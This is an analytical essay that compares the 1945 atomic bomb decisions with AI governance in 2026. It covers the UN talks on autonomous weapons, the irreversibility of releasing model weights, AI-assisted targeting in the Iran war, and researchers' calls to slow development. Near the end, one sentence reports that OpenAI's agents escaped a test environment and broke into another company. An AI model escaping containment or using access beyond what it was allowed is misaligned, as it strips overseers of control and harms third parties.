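The conference opened on 16 November, and Russia immediately blocked the agenda in a dispute over the European Union's right to speak. Delegates spent the week in informal talks. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the proposal became weaker. Early in the week, a clear majority supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. By about two o'clock on Saturday morning, the proposal was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia objected to the word "negotiate" and to the mention of prohibitions and restrictions. Both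 had been removed by 3:30, and the conference agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

Løvold clearly wants a treaty, but sources less committed to one agree with Løvold about the result. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) calls the agreement watered down and says it left open whether future measures would be legally binding. In *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026), Tariq Rauf, a former International Atomic Energy Agency official, says the ambiguity was deliberate. States are to work out these measures in 2027 and 2028. If they fail, Rauf expects the states most committed to a treaty to consider negotiating one outside the convention.

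### The argument that the chance will not come again

Schallenberg's case for urgency has three premises:

1. There is a last point at which governments can still agree on rules that work.
2. Once they have passed it, they cannot get it back.
3. They are at that point now.

If all three are true, delay is about the worst thing governments can do, and even flawed rules are better than more years of talks.

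The second premise is the hardest to assess, because people mean different things when they call a deployment irreversible. They may mean that the harm is permanent, since nobody can bring back the dead. They may mean that the knowledge is permanent, as Nolan does. Or they may mean that the arms race is permanent, because each country that has the weapon gives its rivals a reason to keep theirs. One of these can be true without the others. For example, a government can stop doing something that has already caused permanent harm, and a country can know how to make a weapon without ever making one.

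If the race has started and nobody can stop it, treaty rules are pointless and Karp's advice looks better than Schallenberg's. Schallenberg's argument works only if governments can still prevent the race now but won't be able to stop it later. That may be true, but it is a much more specific claim than "technology is moving fast", and it needs its own evidence.

### What could be undone in 1945

Nothing could undo the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki. But Truman's order of 10 August halted further atomic bombing, and no government has resumed it since. A president could quickly stop deployment in the narrow sense of dropping bombs on cities.

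By contrast, any chance there may have been to keep the idea of a fission bomb from spreading was gone before the Manhattan Project began. Soon after the discovery of fission, physicists outside Germany saw that it might make a bomb possible. Hiroshima then revealed the most useful remaining secret, which was that such a bomb worked.

Building a nuclear bomb takes more than knowing how one works. It also takes plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and making either requires large, expensive plants that are hard to hide. Most of the countries that could have built nuclear weapons have not done so. Rules could therefore still control a great deal even though the knowledge was permanent, and states agreed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty more than twenty years after Hiroshima.

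The arms race fits Schallenberg's argument best, because it continued after the bombing stopped. After the war, Oppenheimer and other scientists pressed for international control of nuclear technology, but as Mecklin notes, the effort failed. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, and the two countries went on to build tens of thousands of warheads, much as the Franck Report had forecast in June 1945.

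It is less clear that using the bomb made the race unstoppable. Soviet scientists were already working on a bomb in 1945, and spies had told their government a good deal about the American one. If Truman had spared Hiroshima, Stalin would still have known that the United States had a weapon he lacked. The last real chance to prevent the race might have come before the bombing or in the negotiations of 1946, or there might never have been one. Eighty years later, it is still hard to say when the race became unstoppable, so people should be cautious about declaring that AI is passing such a point now.

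The arms race was not strictly permanent either. Washington and Moscow eventually signed treaties and dismantled most of their warheads, after decades of danger and enormous expense. Treaties also banned anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, long after armies had begun using them. Bruun and colleagues cite both treaties as precedents for moving negotiations out of a blocked forum. Neither binds countries that refuse to join, and a treaty on autonomous weapons without Russia and the United States would have the same weakness. Still, these cases suggest that a missed chance can often be partly recovered, but with much more danger and expense. That is reason enough to hurry, but it is a weaker claim than saying the chance will never return.

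The premise that now is the last chance to act has held up less well. In October 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on states to conclude a binding instrument by 2026 (Stop Killer Robots, 2023). Schallenberg said in 2024 that the window was closing. By September 2026, according to Geo News, countries were already using weapons that could select targets and apply force without human intervention. If the aim was to have rules before first use, it is too late. In November Guterres was still urging states to "seize this moment". He was right to, because rules can restrain weapons that are already in use, but this also means the earlier moment was not the last chance to act.

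### Downloadable models and Claude Mythos

Some AI developers take a more clearly irreversible step by publishing a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that a computer needs to run the model. Once other people have downloaded the weights, the developer can't recall the copies or stop users from removing the safeguards. A physicist who knew how the bomb worked in 1945 still had no plutonium, whereas someone who downloads a model has the finished product and needs only enough computing power to run it. The largest models need expensive hardware, which limits who can use them at scale, but it is ordinary commercial hardware.

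Publishing a downloadable model is irreversible, so the last chance to decide against it comes just before publication. How much this matters depends on how much harm the model could do.

A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers has more choices. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic restricted access to its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, citing a leap in its hacking ability. It let selected organisations use the model to secure their software, in a programme called Project Glasswing. On 9 June Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. Its announcement, "Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5" (June 2026), described safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

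Anthropic could tighten those safeguards or withdraw the model, so the June release was reversible in a way that publishing the weights would not have been. But the company could not undo any harm done in the meantime or hold back the rest of the field for long. Epoch AI, a research group, found in "Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?" (June 2026) that the model's ability to exploit software flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend, though its practical advantage in finding flaws was unclear. If the trend held, other models would have reached that level within the year anyway. The restriction still gave defenders a useful head start of roughly two months before the general release.

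### AI-assisted targeting and the Minab school

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. *Newsweek* reported in "How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI" (November 2026) that Maven, an AI-enabled system made by Karp's company Palantir, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab.

Nobody has established publicly what part AI played in their deaths. Press reports citing American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, but the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's "Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery" (September 2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario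 Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

The children's deaths are irreversible, whatever the cause, but a government can, at least on paper, reverse the use of AI in targeting by ordering its forces to stop using a program, just as Truman ordered a halt to the bombing. That would probably be harder in practice, because an army that has learned to strike 1,000 targets a day would have to accept striking fewer, possibly while its enemies kept their own systems. Truman had no nuclear-armed enemy in August 1945.

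Minab also exposes a gap in the rules that Schallenberg wanted. If a human approved each target, Maven was not an autonomous weapons system, and a treaty on such systems would not have covered it. Diplomats had spent more than ten years on machines that choose their own targets, while AI had become important in war by helping people choose targets faster. The UN deals with other military uses of AI separately and has made less progress on them. According to Bruun and colleagues, the dangers listed in Guterres's 2025 report on these uses include shorter time for targeting decisions. States held their first UN meeting devoted to military AI on 15–17 June 2026, after the Minab school had been destroyed (Klare 2026, *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*).

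### Gibbons's criticism of the nuclear comparison

Some critics think comparing AI to the bomb was a mistake from the start. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that the comparison is misdirecting American policy. In 2024, for example, a congressional commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire advanced AI, and the following year Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2".

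One of Gibbons's objections is that deployment means different things for nuclear weapons and AI. A president who launches a nuclear weapon causes deaths directly, whereas the head of an AI company who releases a model causes harm only indirectly, when other people later use it for malicious ends. She quotes two experts who wrote in *Foreign Affairs* that nuclear weapons have "no comparable analog" to the public release of a powerful technology that anyone can use and improve.

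Arguments from 1945 can be seriously misleading about AI because they can make its deployment look more reversible than it is. Truman could halt the bombing because every bomb and aircraft belonged to a chain of command that ended with him. A similar order could work for an army's targeting software or a model on a company's own servers, but not for a model that thousands of strangers have downloaded.

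Gibbons does find the comparison useful in one respect, because it draws attention to the danger of leaving enormous decisions to single individuals. The American president alone can order a nuclear strike, and a few company heads decide when to release the most advanced models. Members of Congress have proposed limits on the president's power to use nuclear weapons first, and Gibbons sees a similar concern about the heads of AI companies. In August 1945, however, the standing order let officers in the Pacific drop bombs as they became available, and Truman stopped them by taking personal control. This complicates her point a little, although concentrated power prevented further bombing that week only because Truman chose to use it that way.

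Part of Schallenberg's argument still holds despite these objections. Some steps in AI are irreversible, and people who object to them have to act beforehand. But the steps come at different times, and different people control them. A company decides whether to publish weights, and a defence ministry decides how far to trust a targeting system. Only governments acting together can restrain a race between them, and in Geneva they have just allowed two more years to agree on what to negotiate.

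## What scientists owed in 1945 and what AI researchers owe now

Governments failed to restrain the nuclear race in the 1940s, and no physicist could have done it for them. People who say that scientists must answer for what they build usually mean a more limited duty, though they often don't specify it. They may mean that a scientist should refuse the work, warn others about it, give good advice on how to use the result, or leave the project. Different people did each of these during the war.

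Lise Meitner, who had helped to explain fission, said she would have nothing to do with a bomb when the British asked her in 1943 to join their team at Los Alamos. Joseph Rotblat joined the team and later left. James Franck and Leo Szilard stayed on the bomb project and warned their government. Oppenheimer, whose name now stands for all these choices, also stayed, but he advised the government to use the bomb on Japan.

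### Franck's warning and Oppenheimer's advice

Franck, a Nobel laureate and refugee from Germany, chaired a committee of seven at the Metallurgical Laboratory, the Manhattan Project's branch in Chicago. On 11 June, in *The Franck Report*, Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) urged the government not to use the bomb on Japan without warning. They claimed no authority on national policy, but thought they were obliged to speak because they knew of a grave danger that almost nobody else had heard of.

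The Franck Report was mainly about the arms race. It argued that secrecy would not prevent one, because physicists everywhere understood the basic facts. It predicted that the race would begin in earnest by the morning after the first demonstration of the bomb, and that rivals might then need three or four years to overcome the American head start and eight or ten to draw level. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years later, though Groves had thought it might take twenty.

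The committee gave two arguments against a surprise attack. If an international ban was possible, an attack would ruin the chances of one, because nobody would trust a country that had secretly built such a weapon and suddenly used it. If a ban was impossible, the United States should delay the arms race as long as it could by keeping its rivals unsure whether the bomb worked. Only the first argument supports the committee's proposal to show the bomb to representatives of all the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island, because Stalin would have learned from a public demonstration, just as surely as he did from Hiroshima, that the bomb worked.

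The committee did not rule out bombing Japan after a demonstration, if the United Nations and the American public approved.

Five days later the Scientific Panel gave its own advice in *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* (Compton, Lawrence and colleagues, 1945), which Oppenheimer signed for all four members. The panel reported that their fellow scientists were "not unanimous". Some wanted a purely technical demonstration, and others wanted to save American lives by using the bomb at once. The panel members were closer to the second group. They could think of no demonstration likely to end the war, and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use".

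They also recommended telling Britain, Russia, France and China about the weapon beforehand and asking how to cooperate. But at Potsdam, Truman only mentioned to Stalin that the United States had a new weapon of unusual destructive force.

The Panel ended by saying that scientists had "no claim to special competence" in the political, social and military problems that the bomb raised, although it had just given advice on those problems. The scientists' knowledge of physics could not help them predict whether a demonstration would sway the Japanese government. They could have admitted in 1945, as Oppenheimer did at his 1954 security hearing, that they "didn't know beans about the military situation in Japan" and had assumed an invasion was inevitable because officials had told them so.

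### The Szilard petition and the Chicago poll

Szilard had done as much as anyone to start the American project, but by 1945 he was trying to restrain it. Byrnes was speaking to him when he made the remark about keeping the Russians manageable. In July Szilard wrote directly to Truman. *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945) had 70 signers, including Szilard.

The petition is milder than its reputation. It concedes that atomic attacks might well be effective. It asks that the United States not use the bomb unless it has published its terms in detail and Japan, knowing them, has refused to surrender. It asks Truman to then decide himself whether to use the bomb, with his moral responsibilities in mind.

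Nine days later the Potsdam Declaration set out terms, and Japan's prime minister dismissed them. Truman had arguably met the first request, though terms that left out the emperor were hardly detailed. He did not meet the second, since he left most of the decisions to others. He also did not see the petition. Groves held on to it until 1 August, when it went to Stimson's office and no further. The physicist Edward Teller said that Oppenheimer talked him out of circulating it at Los Alamos.

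Arthur Compton had asked for a poll of the Chicago scientists. In *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists*, Daniels (1945) counted 150 votes, from about two-thirds of the academic staff he could ask.

| Option | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Use the weapon in whatever way is militarily "most effective in bringing about prompt Japanese surrender", at the least human cost to American forces | 23 | 15% |
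| 2. "Give a military demonstration in Japan", followed by "renewed opportunity for surrender" before "full use of the weapon" | 69 | 46% |
| 3. Give "an experimental demonstration in this country" with Japanese representatives present, followed by a new opportunity for surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
| 4. "Withhold military use of the weapons", but show their effectiveness in a public experiment | 16 | 11% |
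| 5. Keep all development of the new weapons as secret as possible, and "refrain from using them in this war" | 3 | 2% |

It isn't certain what the winning option, option 2, meant. A "military demonstration in Japan" could be an explosion over an empty bay, a naval base or a city, as long as a pause followed. Hiroshima fits a literal reading, because Truman repeated the demand for surrender afterwards. Compton, who had just joined Oppenheimer in recommending direct military use, told one of Groves's officers that option 2 matched his own preference. Adding option 2 to option 1 gives 61 percent for military use in Japan. Adding it to options 3 and 4 gives 83 percent for some kind of demonstration before full use or instead of it. Both sums are correct, so the poll can't settle much. It also didn't include the petition's request to publish the surrender terms first.

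Copies of Daniels's memorandum differ on the date of the vote. One widely available copy has "Thursday afternoon, July 18", but 18 July 1945 was a Wednesday. Others have 12 July, which was a Thursday and is almost certainly right. If so, the scientists voted four days before the Trinity test.

### Rotblat's departure and Oppenheimer's later views

Rotblat, a Polish physicist, came to Los Alamos with the British mission in early 1944. He believed that only an Allied bomb could deter Hitler from using a German one. In his 1985 essay *Leaving the Bomb Project*, he recalled hearing Groves say over dinner that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets, who were then American allies. When he learned late in 1944 that the Germans had given up their own effort, he no longer had a reason to build the bomb, and he left the project.

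Security officers suspected Rotblat of planning to spy for the Soviet Union, and he agreed not to tell his colleagues why he was leaving. Those who might have followed him therefore never heard his reasons. Leaving kept him out of work he thought was wrong, but it did not slow the project. He thought many of his colleagues stayed because they were curious to see whether the bomb would work, and others because they hoped it would save American lives.

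Oppenheimer never settled on one account of his own responsibility, though he did not say he regretted building the bomb. In November 1945 he told colleagues at Los Alamos that scientists could not stop such work because they believe it is good to find out how the world works. Two years later he said that physicists had "known sin". In 1954 he said that when you see something "technically sweet", you do it first and argue afterwards about what to do with it.

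He also said that the deep things in science "are found because it was possible to find them". Tallarita (2026) quotes this remark in *Why would anyone build it?* as an example of the belief that discoveries are inevitable. That may be true of fission, but it is much less true of the bomb, which took three years of deliberate work by well over 100,000 people and cost about two billion dollars.

### Whether the scientists knew enough and spoke in time

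Common Dreams' *Those Who Build the Doomsday Machines* (2026) concludes that scientists have considerable influence and therefore a profound moral and political responsibility. The events of 1945 support about half of that claim.

The Chicago scientists knew a lot about the coming arms race but surprisingly little about the bomb itself. The Franck Report predicted a bomb equal to 20,000 tons of TNT "ten years hence", but the Trinity test came close to that five weeks after the report. The scientists also doubted that the first bombs would break Japan's resistance, but they had not read the intercepted cables or the invasion plans. They had good grounds for warning about the race, but weaker grounds for judging what would make Japan surrender.

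They had little influence either. The Panel had more, but used it to recommend what officials already meant to do. If Oppenheimer had written that the four could not agree, Stimson might have taken longer over the question, but one can't reasonably claim much more than that. The scientists had the most power earlier, when the project could not have continued without them, but hardly any of them thought of using it while Germany was still fighting.

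The scientists spoke up late. The Franck Report came ten days after the Interim Committee's recommendation, and the petition came a day after Trinity. But speaking early had not worked for the Danish physicist Niels Bohr, who told both Churchill and Roosevelt in 1944 to approach the Soviet Union before the bomb was ready. They rejected the idea and agreed to have Bohr watched.

### The defence that someone else will build it

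Two physicists in Birmingham, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, set out the original argument for building the bomb in 1940. They thought it might be unsuitable for Britain to use, because it would kill large numbers of civilians. But they also thought Germany might be building one, and that the best answer would be a counter-threat with the same weapon. This is a good argument for having a bomb, but not for dropping one on a country that has none. Szilard and his co-signers drew the natural conclusion, writing that with Germany's defeat the danger was "averted".

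Others defended their work by saying that somebody would build the bomb eventually. James Chadwick, who later led the British mission, became convinced of this in the spring of 1941. Tallarita recounts that he started taking sleeping pills and was still taking them 28 years later. Chadwick was probably right, but delaying the bomb by even a few years might have been valuable. Building a bomb because others will eventually build one can also push them to do so. After Hiroshima, Stalin gave his own bomb programme the highest priority.

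### Coxon's resignation and the calls to slow down

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced that he was leaving Anthropic. He wrote on X that Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". People in the field use "superintelligence" to mean AI far more capable than any human. The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026). Coxon left as Rotblat did, but he made his reasons public and, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported, called on other staff to rethink their work.

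In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but feared that the pressure to race would force it to.

Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on making AI systems do what people intend, said publicly that Coxon was right. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent and said the company did not yet have a plan to solve the problem for superintelligence. He stayed in his job. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), offers a defence of that choice in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, arguing that the size of the risk depends on how people build AI, so careful builders can reduce it. Szilard might have said something similar about staying in Chicago, but anyone who wanted to keep an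 interesting job could make the same argument.

Industry leaders had begun calling for ways to slow down before Coxon resigned. In July more than 1,200 employees of the leading companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the means of slowing down, in case AI systems began designing their successors faster than anyone could understand. As Beatrice Nolan (2026) explains in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, they did not yet ask any company to slow down.

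Four days after Coxon's posts, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), writing that companies must improve their models more slowly. Elon Musk, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis endorsed the essay within nine hours (Berkowitz, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, 2026). Amodei's plan, described in ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), would put outside evaluators inside the companies with badges and laptops. It would then set shared limits among the democracies' laboratories and seek agreements with China. Anthropic committed to the evaluators immediately, and Altman said OpenAI would follow.

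### What the Chinese rival justifies

Tallarita asks why people who think superintelligence might destroy civilisation keep building it, and looks for answers in Richard Rhodes's history of the atomic bomb. He finds several that he also hears from AI developers. They say that nobody can stop a discovery, or that an enemy will get there first. Countries want the weapon as a mark of national power. And people who accept the danger in theory can't quite believe in it. Tallarita admits that this last reason applies to him, since he has worried about AI for years without meaningfully changing his life. It explains Hubinger less convincingly, since he says he really believes in the danger.

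People who argue for continuing to build AI mostly point to an enemy who would build it anyway. Amodei writes that not building AI may leave it to authoritarian powers, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that the United States could not pause "because the Chinese won't pause".

This defence is better supported now than it was at Los Alamos after 1944. Germany had dropped out of the race by then, whereas Chinese companies are building advanced models. But it doesn't justify going at full speed. Amodei himself wrote that the democracies can slow down by as much as their lead over China without falling behind. The defence also gives Anthropic no reason to race OpenAI, since both are American. Coxon said there was sometimes "excessive paranoia" about both rivals.

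The companies reply that none of them can slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains that everyone may be safer if all slow down together, but a company that slows down alone loses to the rest. This is a reason to want rules enforced by inspectors. But any company in a race would make the same argument, even if it had no wish to slow down.

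### Whether the warnings serve the industry

*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive proposed that everyone slow down. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down voluntarily. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know that the proposal was a bid for "regulatory capture", an attempt to shape the rules for the companies' own benefit. The New York legislator Alex Bores accused tech companies of saying one thing and paying lobbyists to do the opposite, and cited OpenAI's efforts to weaken proposals for mandatory audits. There are Cold War precedents. *Strange Stability* (Matias, 2026) describes Benjamin Wilson's history of experts who argued for arms control in public and worked for weapons-makers in private.

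The suspicion doesn't fit Coxon well. He left two months before any of his Anthropic shares vested, although he still had a stake in OpenAI. Hubinger probably didn't help sell shares either by saying that the company had no plan. The chief executives are harder to clear, and Sacks's dare is a fair test of them. Letting in evaluators costs a company a little. OpenAI's decision not to go public in 2026, which Altman attributed to safety work, may have cost more. Slowing down while a rival catches up would cost far more than either.

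Philip Ball has a different complaint in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*. He says the industry has set the terms of the debate and journalists assume its staff must know best. He has a point. The laboratories know things outsiders don't, since they work with new models weeks before the public does, as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) notes. But no experiment shows that the chance of extinction is above 10 percent. Hubinger gave a personal estimate, and his job doesn't make it a measurement, just as the Scientific Panel couldn't tell from physics what Japan's generals would do. Still, Franck's committee had also worked on the bomb project, and ignoring their forecast would have been a mistake.

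Some critics also worry that talk of extinction distracts from harm that AI is already doing. Before September, according to Axios, much of the public's anger was about lost jobs, deepfakes, power bills and data centres. The worry is reasonable because attention is limited, but some of the proposed remedies would help with both kinds of harm. In July, for example, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into another company, Hugging Face. That incident had nothing to do with extinction, but an evaluator based at OpenAI might have caught it.

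Forlini (2026) objected that Coxon never said what anyone was supposed to do. This is a fair criticism of Coxon's posts. In his petition, Szilard asked one man for two specific things. The July statement and Amodei's plan are closer to the petition in that respect than Coxon's resignation was.

### Secrecy, private companies and the freedom to quit

The Manhattan Project's scientists worked in secret for a government at war. The Franck Report carried a warning that showing it to unauthorised people was a crime. After the war someone compiled lists classifying the petition's signers as "Important" or "Not Important", often noting when a signer had stopped working for the project. Gene Dannen, who published details of the lists with the petition, concludes that officials probably used them for retaliation.

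Coxon could quit on a Tuesday and give interviews the next day, but speaking out still seems to carry some risk. In the copy of the July statement's list that akrolsmir (2026) saved in *Pacing the Frontier*, 267 of the 1,134 signatories, almost a quarter, were anonymous, even though OpenAI had helped to word the statement and Amodei had signed it. Publicly criticising one's employer presumably takes more nerve than signing such a statement. Money also discourages people from leaving, because Anthropic employees must stay six months before they own any shares.

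The heads of the AI companies are in a very different position from Oppenheimer's. He could recommend for or against using the bomb, but Stimson and Truman did not have to listen. Amodei and Altman can slow their own companies' work whenever they choose, and Karpf wants people to stop entrusting Amodei with so much power. Export controls do limit the two chief executives' freedom, and Anthropic suspended two of its models for several weeks in the summer of 2026 to comply with them. But when Amodei and Altman ask Washington to make everyone slow down, that decision is already partly theirs.
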